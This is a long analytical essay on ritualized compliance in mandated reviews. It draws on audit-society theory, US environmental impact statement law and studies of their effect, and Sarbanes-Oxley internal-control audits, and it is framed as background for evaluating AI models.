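# Ritualized compliance in mandated audits and what it predicts for AI evaluation

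## What it means for an audit to become a ritual

Many laws require an organization to have its plans, controls or products reviewed. An agency that wants to build a dam must first study how it would affect the river. A company that sells shares to the public must let outside accountants examine its books, and a chemical plant may have to let an engineer sample what leaves its pipes. Newer laws, including Illinois's, extend this requirement to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

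A review requirement is milder than a prohibition, because the organization usually keeps the decision and only has to study the likely effects before it acts. This also makes the law's effect hard to see. Suppose an agency commissions a four-hundred-page study of a proposed dam, then builds it on the site its engineers picked two years earlier. The agency has obeyed the law, but the archived file doesn't show whether the study would have stopped a bad dam or whether none of the decision-makers opened it.

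An organization practices *ritual compliance* when it carries out and documents a required review but would have made the same decision without it. A report is therefore not enough to show whether a review has become a ritual.

### Audits, assessments and evaluations

Some of the disputes described below come from using the word "audit" too broadly. In the narrow sense, an audit is an independent examination of an organization's account of itself. For example, accountants compare a company's reported sales with a sample of its invoices and bank records, then give an opinion on whether the report is fair. An impact assessment, by contrast, is a forecast. Before choosing a route, a highway department estimates how much wetland each option would destroy.

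A compliance audit checks whether an organization followed stated rules, which it may have written itself. If a hospital's policy requires a supervisor to do a monthly review of the log showing who opened which patient records, the auditor looks for twelve signed reviews. An adequacy assessment judges whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of the organization's own rules. The assessor would ask whether a monthly look at the log could catch a snooping employee at all. The hospital could pass the compliance audit by following its policy, even if the policy protected no patients.

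Model evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or weak safeguards. For example, testers might give a model access to a mock company network and measure how far it gets in breaking in. Someone has to decide separately how far is too far and what the developer should do if the model gets there.

### Power's argument

The best-known account of audit as ritual is Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, set out to explain what he called an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Medical, environmental, value-for-money, teaching and many other audits had joined financial audits.

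Power traced the growth to political demands for accountability. Financial auditing had developed to deal with distrust between the investors who own a company and the managers who run it. In the 1980s the British government applied the same model to public services. It was giving hospitals, schools and agencies more responsibility for running themselves but still wanted central control, and audit seemed to allow both. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) quotes Power's earlier claim, from a 1994 paper, that audit "saves the appearance of central control".

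An auditor, however, can examine only what leaves a trace. Sales leave invoices, but good teaching and good nursing leave very little, so a school or hospital that expects an audit has to create records such as written objectives, indicators, logs and signatures. Power calls this making things auditable, and he has come to see it as central. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) locates the "generative engine" of the audit society in the control systems and reporting structures that organizations build so that outsiders can inspect them. On this view, much of what an audit does happens before any auditor arrives. A change that an organization makes because it expects a review is an *anticipatory effect*. Such a change may improve the work itself or only the records of it.

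The auditor also starts to check different things. Nobody can sit in every classroom, and it is far easier to check whether the school has a procedure for monitoring its teachers and whether somebody signed the forms. Power's 1994 paper describes this as a move from inspecting what an organization does to inspecting its system for monitoring itself. Accountants call such systems internal controls, meaning the procedures an organization uses to make sure that people follow its rules and that its reports are accurate. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audits of large listed companies' financial controls. Checking controls is often sensible, since a good control catches errors that a sample of transactions would miss. But the auditor is then not examining the work directly, and an organization can have excellent controls on paper while the work itself is going badly.

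Power sees two ways for audits to go wrong. One is *decoupling*, in which the organization keeps its formal procedures separate from its working decisions, so that the procedures can satisfy outsiders without affecting anything else. In a decoupled school, a deputy head assembles the inspection file every spring and the teachers teach as they always did. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) quotes a passage from the book in which Power suggests looking for a first sign of decoupling in new units whose job is to manage the external audit: audit committees, internal auditors, audit officers. This is a weak sign, since the same unit might equally be the one place where an auditor's findings are considered.

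The other failure is *colonization*, in which auditing reshapes the work itself around what can be checked. In this case the teachers do change how they teach, dropping whatever will not show up in the file. Power's 2019 paper quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on places where the "language of indicators takes over the language of service". Decoupling and colonization have opposite effects on daily work, and a remedy for one can cause the other. If a regulator responds to a decoupled school by tying its budget to the file, the teachers will start shaping their lessons to fit the file.

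Neither failure has to damage auditing's reputation. In the 1994 paper, Power wrote that "submission to audit establishes legitimacy regardless of the operational substance of audit". He also wrote that the public expects auditors to catch fraud and warn of collapse, which is much more than they provide. Auditors and regulators are in no hurry to correct this, he argued, because auditors' fees reflect the high expectations and regulators can point to the audit as proof of supervision.

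### Ceremony, and the courts that accept it

Power was building on an older idea in sociology. Organizations everywhere have elaborate formal structures, such as departments, plans, policies and evaluation systems, but researchers kept finding that daily work was only loosely connected to them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations keep these structures because they earn legitimacy, which brings in money and protection whether or not the structures improve the work. A company puts up "No Smoking" signs, enforced or not, partly so that nobody can accuse it of negligence. It commissions econometric analyses that perhaps no one reads or believes, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they acted prudently.

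These structures often fit the work poorly. An organization would get less done if it enforced all of them, but it would lose its standing if it openly dropped them. Managers resolve this conflict by decoupling, which means they leave the structure in place, let staff sort out the real work informally, and avoid collecting information that would expose the difference. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan write, meaning that a hospital reports the treatments it gave and pays less attention to its cure rates.

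Inspection threatens this arrangement because it can uncover what everyone has agreed to overlook. Meyer and Rowan therefore predict that such organizations will minimize inspection and make what remains ceremonial. They also expect outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government departments to generally accept credentials and categories at face value, because this keeps relations with the organization more stable than prying would.

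Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a continuum, from producers whose output others can easily judge to those with uncertain methods and results that are hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells and discredit a bad one in court, but it is much harder to assess a high school's graduates this way. The theory therefore predicts more ceremony where people can't readily tell good output from bad. This prediction is awkward for anyone designing a mandatory review, because legislators are most tempted to require a review of the process when they have no good measure of the result.

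Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and listed studies that might test them, but they did not measure how often inspection turns into ceremony. They did not regard ceremony as fraud, since people who publicly commit to a procedure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They also took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, traced the same process into the courts. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment, but it left much unclear about what employers must do to comply. Personnel professionals filled the gap with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue that companies came to equate these structures with compliance and that judges later adopted the same view. Edelman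 uses the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which the organizations a law is meant to regulate end up supplying much of its meaning. In her book *Working Law*, as quoted in Antoinette Hetzler's review, she writes that many diversity programs are "little more than cosmetic compliance" and often coexist with discriminatory practices.

Some statistical evidence supports the part about judges. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman took a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the first thirty-five years after the 1964 Act. They recorded whether the judge had inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of a policy or procedure, without looking at how it worked. Employers did much better when judges reasoned this way. The finding is a correlation, and other explanations could account for part of it. Judges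 who favor employers may both defer to their procedures and rule for them, and some employers with good procedures may really discriminate less. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a later essay, also objects that turning legal duties into management practice is not always harmful.

Edelman argues that a procedure can become a ritual because of how the authority above it behaves, an idea that Power and Meyer and Rowan mostly leave implicit. If a judge or regulator accepts the existence of a procedure as proof of the result, the organization loses a good reason to make the procedure work. Edelman thinks this is most likely where the law is ambiguous, clear measures of the outcome are missing, and professionals stand between the law and the people who have to follow it.

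### Rules that nobody follows and rules that do not help

"Decoupling" so far has meant a gap between what the policy says and what people do, which Bromley and Powell (2012) call policy–practice decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, they argue that this common understanding hides a second problem, means–ends decoupling, in which people may follow a rule faithfully while the rule does little for its goal. They think this second problem is now more widespread and does more damage. As outsiders press organizations harder to do what their policies say, one would expect organizations to ignore fewer rules and to follow more rules that do little for their goals.

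Bromley, Powell and their colleague Hokyu Hwang saw both in a study of charities. They interviewed the leaders of a random sample of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly about strategic planning, a business practice that funders often demand. Ninety-three of the nonprofits had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some of these adopted a plan but never put it into effect. Others planned routinely but could not connect the planning to the charity's purpose.

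This distinction matters for mandated reviews because a compliance audit can detect a rule that nobody follows but not one that everyone follows to no purpose. The audit checks only whether people follow the rule, so detecting a futile one takes an adequacy assessment or evidence about results. Ritual compliance, as defined above, belongs with the futile rules. The organization does carry out the review the law requires, so an official cannot detect the problem by counting completed reviews.

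Such a review also burdens the organization. When it is unclear how means relate to ends, Bromley and Powell expect organizations to become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually, and divert resources from their main goals.

### What the critics say

Power's book became influential far outside accounting, and its critics included other accounting scholars. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, questioned his account of why auditing had grown, his definition of audit, what he meant by auditability, and how he related audit to performance measurement. The last point matters because a government that publishes a league table of hospitals is measuring their performance, but there may be no auditor involved. If the table makes hospitals behave badly, it is not obvious that auditing is to blame. Humphrey and Owen also thought that auditing could play a more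 positive role than Power generally allowed.

Maltby is much harsher. She points out that Power starts his 1994 paper by declining to define audit and saying that what matters is how people use the idea. That lets him treat financial, environmental and medical audits as one thing, and every new use of the word then becomes further evidence for his thesis. It also lets him pass over checks that are obviously useful. Maltby's example is British product standards, which help to distinguish safe electrical goods from ones that electrocute people.

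Maltby also complains that Power leaves out the people who would gain from an audit that worked, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them in time. Charities and trade unions regularly demand environmental and social audits, and companies regularly resist them, which would be odd if everyone knew the audits were empty. Sometimes an audit embarrasses the company that paid for it. Maltby's example is a 1997 report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young that revealed lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam. The report is good evidence against the claim that commissioned audits only reassure, though it does not by itself establish that the factory became safer.

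I find no way around one of these objections.

Power drew his examples from places where auditing had already spread and disappointed, which social scientists call sampling on the dependent variable. Researchers can learn a lot from these examples about how auditing fails, but cannot use them to estimate how often it does.

Power responded to his critics in a 2000 essay, *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts*. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three criticisms of the book: its concentration on Britain, its selection of cases, and its lack of any mechanism to explain why auditing persists when so many people complain about it.

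His 2019 paper explains how this happens. It centers on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider trace a reported figure back to the events behind it. Suppose a government requires universities to report on the social and economic impact of their research, as Britain's did. Staff have to decide what counts as impact, collect evidence of it and store the evidence where an assessor can find it. They may regard the exercise as crude at first. Power argues that after doing it several times, they come to treat the resulting accounts as facts and carry the same habits over to the next thing they are asked to report, so auditing spreads from below through people who know its faults.

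The same mechanism leads Power to a milder verdict than the one in his book. A value that nobody records is easy to neglect. Once staff have to account for safety or diversity, managers can see it and act on it, and it becomes more real inside the organization. Power now concedes that auditing may be "value-enhancing" and describes a trade-off between the risks and benefits of accounting for values. The paper is theoretical and contains no estimate of how often the benefits outweigh the risks.

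### What would have happened without the review

Audits may be empty, harmful or useful, and the theories alone cannot establish which kind a particular law has produced. That requires a test that could come out either way, so this report compares what the organization decided with what it would have decided if nobody had required the review.

An invented example shows why the obvious ways of counting go wrong. Suppose a law requires a review of every large construction project, and an agency puts 100 projects through it in one year. The agency completes all 100 reports and changes 5 projects after reading the reviewers' findings. It had already redesigned another 20 before the reviews began because its engineers expected the reviewers to object. The other 75 go ahead as originally designed.

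The law changed 25 of the 100 projects. Five changed at review, and 20 were redesigned earlier, an anticipatory effect that would not have occurred without the law. An official who counts completed reports will put the law's success at 100 out of 100, which greatly overstates its effect because the other 75 projects did not change at all. A skeptic who counts only the changes made at review will miss the early redesigns and may call the law a ritual.

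Even the count of 25 depends on assumptions about why each change was made. The engineers might have made 8 of the 20 early changes anyway because they had found a cheaper design, and a lawsuit might have forced 1 of the 5 late changes. If so, the law caused 12 early changes and 4 late ones, or 16 in all. The agency may also have avoided proposing some projects because it knew they would fare badly, and no count includes those.

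The early and late changes are probably connected. Engineers redesign in advance because they think a bad review could have consequences for them. If no review alters a project for years, they may stop redesigning early. A few late changes can therefore sustain a larger number of early ones. If there are no late changes at all, it could be because everyone has learned to prepare well or because no one fears the review.

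The test works poorly on a single decision, because a sound plan should come through an honest review unchanged, and the dam at the beginning may have been such a plan. Over many decisions this ambiguity shrinks, since it is unlikely that every plan was already sound. The test also registers change of any kind, including the kind that Power calls colonization. If the agency redesigned its 20 projects only to make them easier to document, the law had an effect but did not help the river. Applying the test therefore requires looking at what changed as well as how much.

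Nobody can observe what an organization would have decided without the requirement. The best substitute is a comparison group exempted from the review by lottery, so that only chance separates the two groups. Without a lottery, researchers can compare organizations just above and just below the size at which a law applies, or the same organizations before and after the law took effect. Often the only evidence is a paper trail, such as a dated draft, a budget line or the minutes of a meeting where managers made the decision before the review began.

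## Environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 is one of the oldest and most copied laws that require a study before a decision. Congress passed it when many people had come to see the federal government as a cause of serious environmental damage. The agencies that built dams, highways and energy facilities were eager to build, and *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) recounts that nothing in their missions required them to consider the harm. The Act requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Congress later borrowed the design for privacy assessments.

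### From screening to full statement

An agency first decides how much study a proposal needs, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes three options. Some actions need no study because they fall under a categorical exclusion, a list of routine activities the agency has already judged harmless. If the agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know, it generally writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that can end in a "finding of no significant impact". If the effects will be significant, the agency has to prepare a full environmental impact statement.

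An agency preparing a full statement asks the public and other agencies which issues to cover, publishes a draft, collects comments and responds to them in the final version. The Environmental Protection Agency must separately review and comment on each statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Anyone with standing who thinks the preparing agency skipped a step or did the analysis poorly can sue.

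An agency may need a finished review before it can issue a permit, but the review does not approve or reject the project. An agency that finds its dam would destroy a trout fishery may still build the dam, as long as it studied and disclosed the loss. The agency that wants the dam usually also writes the study.

### What a lawsuit can win

Congress did not specify in the Act what would happen to an agency that ignored it, so the courts had to work this out.

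The first landmark case concerned a nuclear power plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules required an environmental report with each license application, but its hearing boards did not have to consider the report unless somebody raised an environmental issue. In 1971 a federal appeals court rejected these rules, holding that Congress had not meant the Act to be a "paper tiger". Opponents of a project now had leverage, because a judge could hold up an agency until it did the study properly. The court also left open a small chance that a judge could overturn the decision itself, if the agency had balanced the environment against other considerations arbitrarily or had clearly given it too little weight.

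The Supreme Court all but closed that opening in *Strycker's Bay* (1980). The federal housing department had approved low-income housing on a site in Manhattan. An appeals court thought the department had given too little weight to the effects of concentrating such housing there, and too much to the two-year delay that a different site would cause. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences, a judge may not reweigh them. Plaintiffs could still argue that an agency had overlooked a harm, but they had little hope of winning on the claim that it had weighed the harm badly.

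In *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a Forest Service study of a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The study listed ways to protect a mule deer herd and the valley's air but did not settle on a plan. The Court held that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the agency had to discuss such measures in its impact statement but did not have to adopt them or even finish designing them.

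Plaintiffs were left mainly with the power to delay projects. If they found a missing alternative or an effect that the agency had ignored, a court could still set the approval aside while the agency rewrote its study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) weakened that power too. The agency in that case had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court faulted the statement for not dealing properly with the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, reaffirming that courts owe agencies substantial deference on how broad and detailed a statement should be (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*).

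The justices also held that a flawed statement does not necessarily require a court to cancel the approval, at least if there is no reason to think a better one might have led the agency to reject the project. An agency that had made up its mind before the review can plausibly argue that more analysis would not have changed its decision, so a more perfunctory review may make the approval easier to defend.

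### The law in December 2026

Congress and the White House have also been cutting back the Act. In 2023 Congress capped most full statements at 150 pages, not counting appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish them. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, withdrew the regulations that had applied across the government. In *What's Left of NEPA?* (October 2026), the law professor Dan Farber described the Act as "dramatically weakened in the past three years".

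A larger change came on December 3, 2026, when the president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Senate had passed the bill by 62 votes to 33. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reported that it put new limits on the duration of lawsuits and on the scope and length of reviews. Renewable energy developers, manufacturers, the oil and gas industry and many unions supported the bill, but many environmental advocates and several tribal groups did not.

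In the memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, the lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) analyzed the version of the bill that its sponsors introduced in October, before the Senate changed it. That version exempted more projects from review, cut the time limit for suing from six years to 150 days and sent cases directly to the appeals courts. Bookbinder did not think the shorter deadline mattered much, since anyone who has followed a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue. He objected more to the new rules on judicial review as a whole, which he thought would make what was left of the Act unenforceable. He worried most about a separate part of the bill that would permanently lock in the terms of a project's federal permits and make them very hard to enforce.

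Courts are still deciding whether renewing a waste permit requires an environmental review at all. The question arose in a case about hazardous waste on Guam, argued on October 7, 2026.

Almost all the evidence on how the Act affects decisions dates from before these changes, when an agency had more to fear from a lawsuit.

### Whether decisions changed

*Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (Friesema and Culhane, 1976), an early study by two political scientists, drew on several hundred statements they had read and about 100 reviews they had taken part in. The reviews covered 20 lead agencies and projects in 30 states.

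The authors considered the statements poor social science. One agency justified a scenic road in New Mexico partly with a mail survey of local merchants that had a 5 percent response rate. The Forest Service overstated the demand for a ski development by 600 percent because of an arithmetic mistake. The Army Corps of Engineers claimed a dam would improve the air because its reservoir would flood a grove of pines that gave off "noxious emissions".

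They nevertheless estimated that agencies had changed their decisions to some degree in about half of these cases. The statements rarely improved, and where they did, the decision was less likely to change. A likely reason is that an agency can often satisfy a critic by adding a few pages to the statement without changing the project. At Calvert Cliffs, for example, the opponents won their case and the commission had to produce an adequate statement, but the plant went into operation anyway.

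The figure of one half is rough, because Friesema and Culhane were judging the results of their own efforts in reviews they had chosen to join, and "to some degree" could mean anything from a minor design change to a canceled project. The rate was probably lower in reviews without critics as skilled and persistent as they were.

Two decades later, the Council on Environmental Quality asked supporters and critics with experience of the process how well it worked. Its report, *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), called the law a success that had made agencies take a hard look at the consequences of their actions and had brought the public into the process. Participants also reported that reviews often began too late and that agencies made decisions before hearing from the public. The council oversees the law it was assessing, and the views it gathered cannot show how many decisions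 changed.

Researchers in Britain came closer to measuring this. A British developer submits the environmental assessment and a planning authority decides whether to grant consent, so researchers could ask planning officers what the assessment had contributed. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) brought together a dozen studies, mostly British and Dutch. In the most useful one, Christopher Wood and Carys Jones examined 40 consent decisions through documents and interviews. About 35 percent of the planning officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation.

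But when asked what would have happened without the assessment, only one officer, or 3 percent, thought the decision would have been reversed. Another 47 percent thought the assessment had made no difference to the decision. The remaining 50 percent agreed, but saw other benefits, such as information they could use in setting conditions on the project.

Nearly all of these assessments were rituals if judged only by whether a project got consent, but a project can change substantially without affecting that decision. Wood and Jones found that developers had modified about two-thirds of the projects, and that 31 percent of the projects changed only before the statement came out. A planning officer who sees only the finished proposal could easily miss these early changes, which are anticipatory effects.

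The two-thirds figure may overstate how much assessment changes projects. For the ten projects that went to a public inquiry, the researchers also asked who had changed what because of the assessment's findings. The planning inspectors identified no project modified before or during the inquiry for that reason, and the developers identified one. Other studies found that the changes were often small. In a British survey by Kobus and Lee, 47 percent of projects had minor changes and 11 percent had major ones. Cashmore and colleagues concluded that assessment mostly fine-tunes designs and seldom affects basic decisions such as a project's location.

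Whether an assessment appears to affect a decision also depends heavily on how researchers look for an effect. A Dutch government study judged the same ten assessments in three ways. The researchers found an effect on the consent decision in two cases from the project documents, in four by reconstructing what had happened, and in six by asking the people involved. Either the documents miss a lot of real influence or the participants claim too much, and probably both are true. Wood and Jones noticed that when officials credited an assessment with more than marginal influence, their own summary reports did not support the claim.

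None of these methods detects projects that were never proposed. Cashmore and colleagues cite some evidence that assessment deters the worst proposals, but note that this effect would be extremely hard to measure.

The forecasts would be easier to check, since anyone can observe the effects once the dam is built. Paul Culhane did check them in later work. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, his 1987 survey and another by a different researcher found that specialists often relied on professional judgment and made predictions too vague to validate. For example, a forecast that traffic noise "may increase" is almost impossible to disprove. Culhane wrote in 1993 that "relatively few post-EIS audits have been conducted by anyone." An agency therefore runs little risk in making optimistic forecasts and has few chances to learn from its mistakes.

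*Effectiveness in NEPA decision making* (2019), a review from the University of Arizona, concluded that after fifty years and many thousands of reviews, understanding of what the Act had achieved was still limited. It also found that researchers rarely used theories that could predict when a review would work. The studies described here are also weakened by having no comparison group of similar projects that escaped review.

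### How a duty to study can change a project

A review that cannot stop a project can still affect it in several ways, most of which have little to do with officials reading the statement and changing their minds.

Full statements take time and money and attract opponents, so an agency may make a project less harmful to avoid having to write one. Suppose a highway department plans a bridge that would fill ten acres of wetland. If it moves the supports, fills only one acre and restores another nearby, it may be able to write a shorter environmental assessment and find no significant impact. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* credits the law professor Brad Karkkainen with noticing how strong this incentive is. Anyone who studies only full statements will miss such improvements.

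This incentive may also lead an agency to avoid useful work that could require a full statement, such as managing a forest to reduce the risk of fire. The agency may also not keep its promises. Ortolano and Shepherd reported that few assessment programs anywhere required sponsors to carry out the mitigation they had proposed, and that few researchers had checked whether sponsors did so. New South Wales, Australia, was an exception because citizens could take a developer to court for failing to carry out agreed measures.

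Agencies also have this incentive only because full statements are a burden. If a reform makes the statements shorter and less vulnerable to lawsuits, agencies have less reason to reduce a project's environmental effects to avoid having to write one.

The Act also changed who worked for the agencies. In the 1970s the Army Corps of Engineers set up environmental units in more than 35 district and division offices and hired several hundred environmental professionals. It hired many of them to write impact statements, but some learned to influence the engineers, and a few could stop a bad proposal through office politics. Serge Taylor, who studied this process in the Corps and the Forest Service in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), argued that the specialists inside an agency and the critics outside it strengthened each other. The critics could sue, which gave the engineers a reason to listen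 to the specialists, and the specialists produced studies that the critics could use.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if, as Power suggests, a new unit for handling audits is a first sign of decoupling. The Corps's new units could have kept the paperwork away from the engineers, and some offices probably did this more than others.

Delay is a cruder way to influence an agency. In one of Friesema and Culhane's cases, an agency wanted to seed clouds, but critics of the draft statement raised so many detailed points that the seeding season passed before the agency could finish its reply. The scenic road in New Mexico spent so long in reviews and lawsuits that inflation raised its cost, and the state refused to pay its share of the increase. An agency that knows this can happen may prefer to give critics some of what they want. But delay can kill a useful project as easily as a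 bad one.

Publishing the statement also brings in people the agency would not otherwise hear from. Friesema and Culhane compared the comments on Forest Service statements in 1973 with the everyday contacts of 28 district rangers. Logging, grazing and other development interests accounted for two-thirds of the rangers' contacts but only 17 percent of the comments. Environmentalists and conservationists accounted for 7 percent of the contacts and a quarter of the comments.

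These comments can matter even if the agency ignores them, because other officials may read them. The Soil Conservation Service was unmoved by a warning that one of its projects in Idaho would leave too little water in a trout stream. But the project also needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, which agreed to grant one only if the fishery survived, and that condition ended the project.

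The agencies sometimes used this to their advantage. The Forest Service would use a draft statement to draw attention to the weak points of a developer's plan and encourage critics to write in. It could then tell the developer that public pressure had forced it to impose stricter terms.

Friesema and Culhane thought experiences like these were changing how agencies planned. Some agencies had begun to anticipate objections and add protective measures to their proposals, or to drop a proposal before the public heard of it.

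### Who can make the sponsor listen

Many assessments have none of these effects. Ortolano and Shepherd think this is usually because the assessment comes too late. A sponsor doesn't want to pay for a study until the project is likely to go ahead, and by then it has committed to a site and design. The Corps took about ten years to get from planning to construction, and wrote its impact statement late in that period. Mitigation is the easiest thing to change at that stage, which helps explain why it is the most common result.

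To explain the exceptions, Leonard Ortolano and two colleagues argued in 1987 that assessment becomes part of planning where a "control mechanism" makes the project's sponsor take it seriously. For example, a law might let an environmental agency, or citizens acting through the courts, block a project if its assessment is inadequate or if the project would do harm that the sponsor could have reduced.

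The idea fits the cases that Ortolano and Shepherd collected. Control came mainly from the courts in the United States and from an independent board in Ontario. The board held hearings and made the final decision on the projects referred to it, unless the provincial cabinet overruled it. A sponsor in Ontario had to persuade someone outside its organization that the project was acceptable, which the Act does not require of US agencies.

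The Australian federal program shows what can happen when outside enforcement is weak. The minister who proposed a project also decided whether it needed an impact statement, and citizens could not sue unless the project directly harmed them. Between 1975 and 1985, ministers called for fewer than ten statements a year, covering about 4 percent of the proposals considered significant. In the Philippines under Marcos, the environmental agency tried to influence projects that belonged to more powerful ministries, and those ministries obstructed the whole program.

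The control need not be part of the assessment law. In the Idaho case it was an unrelated permit, and in New Mexico it was the state's share of the money. At Hydro-Québec, the Canadian power company, it was new assessment rules combined with strong public resistance to its dams. In the late 1970s the company's environmental unit wrote statements for projects that others had already planned. By the early 1990s the company had a vice president for the environment and ran assessments alongside the rest of its planning.

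Ortolano and Shepherd point out, however, that a control mechanism can make a sponsor do a careful assessment without making the sponsor do it early. A court looks at the finished statement, so an agency can choose the site first, write an excellent study afterward and win its case.

The examples are also limited as evidence because a control is easy to find after the fact in any case where assessment worked. A fair test would identify the controls in advance and compare projects that had them with similar projects that did not.

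### Lawsuits and longer documents

The courts are the main control on impact statements in the United States, and they also get much of the blame for what the statements have become. An agency that expects a lawsuit writes for the judge. Any effect it leaves out could give a plaintiff an argument, but a judge is unlikely to punish it for including too much. The Council on Environmental Quality found in 1997 that agencies sometimes tried to write "litigation-proof" documents, which took more time and money without necessarily being better. Many were too long and technical for people to use. This resembles what Power calls colonization, with the judge in the auditor's place.

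Politicians who want to limit the Act put the complaint more strongly. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office blamed "decades of frivolous NGO litigation and judicial activism" in a press release, *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* (2025), and praised the Supreme Court for confirming that the Act is purely procedural. In *Seven County*, the Court had similarly complained that project opponents had learned to use a modest procedural requirement to slow or stop construction.

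Earthjustice and other environmental groups call it a "persistent myth" that environmental reviews are the main cause of permitting delays, according to Latitude Media's *House passes SPEED Act, a first step toward broader permitting reform*. This answers the charge of delay but doesn't explain why the documents are so long.

The council found that agencies sometimes consulted people only after effectively making a decision. People who felt ignored then opposed even worthwhile projects, and the agencies protected themselves with longer documents. If that is right, consulting earlier would improve the documents more than restricting lawsuits would, though the council did not test this.

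Defenders of the lawsuits also argue that without them an agency could ignore the Act. *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026) argued that the law would be virtually impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies in court, especially against officials acting in bad faith. Friesema and Culhane's experience supports at least part of this argument. They found that the threat of a lawsuit seemed very real to officials and often made them treat a detailed comment with respect.

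Lawsuits may well have made the documents longer and less readable while making agencies more willing to change their projects. Friesema and Culhane saw decisions change far more often than documents improved, so the quality of the documents is a poor guide to the law's effect.

The new limits on lawsuits may make it possible to separate the influence of the specialists from that of the threat of being sued. If agencies keep redesigning projects early when they have less to fear from the courts, the specialists and the habits they brought are probably enough to sustain the practice. If early redesigns become rarer, the threat of a lawsuit was probably a large part of why agencies made them, even in the many cases where nobody sued.

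## Internal-control audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an outside auditor tests the financial controls of every large company listed in the United States each year, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The Act therefore depends less on people choosing to sue than environmental reviews do, which have force mainly when somebody is willing to go to court.

Congress passed the Act after the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom hid how badly they were doing and then collapsed. Both had published audited accounts, so legislators focused on the internal procedures companies use to produce their accounts.

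### Two reports on the same controls

Section 404 of the Act governs these procedures. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a Government Accountability Office report for Congress, explains the section's two main requirements. Under 404(a), a company's managers assess their own controls each year and state in the annual report whether the controls are effective. Under 404(b), the auditor who examines the company's accounts also gives an opinion on the controls. The company pays this auditor, just as factories paid their auditors in Gujarat's pollution audits.

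Under Section 404, a control is a procedure that keeps errors and fraud out of the financial statements, such as a rule about who may record a sale. The section does not cover product safety, although AI audit laws now also use the phrase "internal controls".

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approves the board's rules and budget.

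Managers and auditors look for material weaknesses. A control has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that it will miss an error large enough to matter to investors. Under the current auditing standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a company's controls cannot be considered effective if there is even one material weakness. A company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are accurate, because the error need not have happened.

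An auditor who finds a material weakness at the end of the year issues an adverse opinion, which the company must publish. The auditor cannot force the company to fix anything, and there is no automatic fine. The company can still receive a clean opinion on its accounts, because the auditor can check the figures directly. Any pressure to fix the weakness has to come from directors, investors or regulators who read the opinion.

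Investors may put little pressure on companies that receive adverse internal-control reports. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, reviewed the research for a House subcommittee and found little evidence that these reports lower a company's share price. However, companies that report weaknesses for several years in a row may have to pay more to raise money.

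### Two signatures on a sale

Suppose a company sells industrial machines. Its managers earn bonuses on annual sales, so one of them may be tempted to record a January sale in December. To prevent this, the company requires both a sales accountant and the controller, who runs the accounting department, to sign the entry for any sale above $1 million. Before signing, each is supposed to check that the customer has signed the contract and that the machine has left the warehouse.

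The auditor first tests the design of this control by asking whether both people would catch a sale recorded too early if they did exactly what the policy asks. If their papers included the contract but no shipping record, they would miss it however careful they were. This test is an adequacy assessment, since a company can fail it while following all of its own rules.

The auditor then tests whether the control operates as designed. AS 2201 ranks four ways to test this, from weakest evidence to strongest: asking the controller whether she checks the dates, which is not enough by itself; watching her do it; inspecting the signed entries; and repeating the check from the underlying papers.

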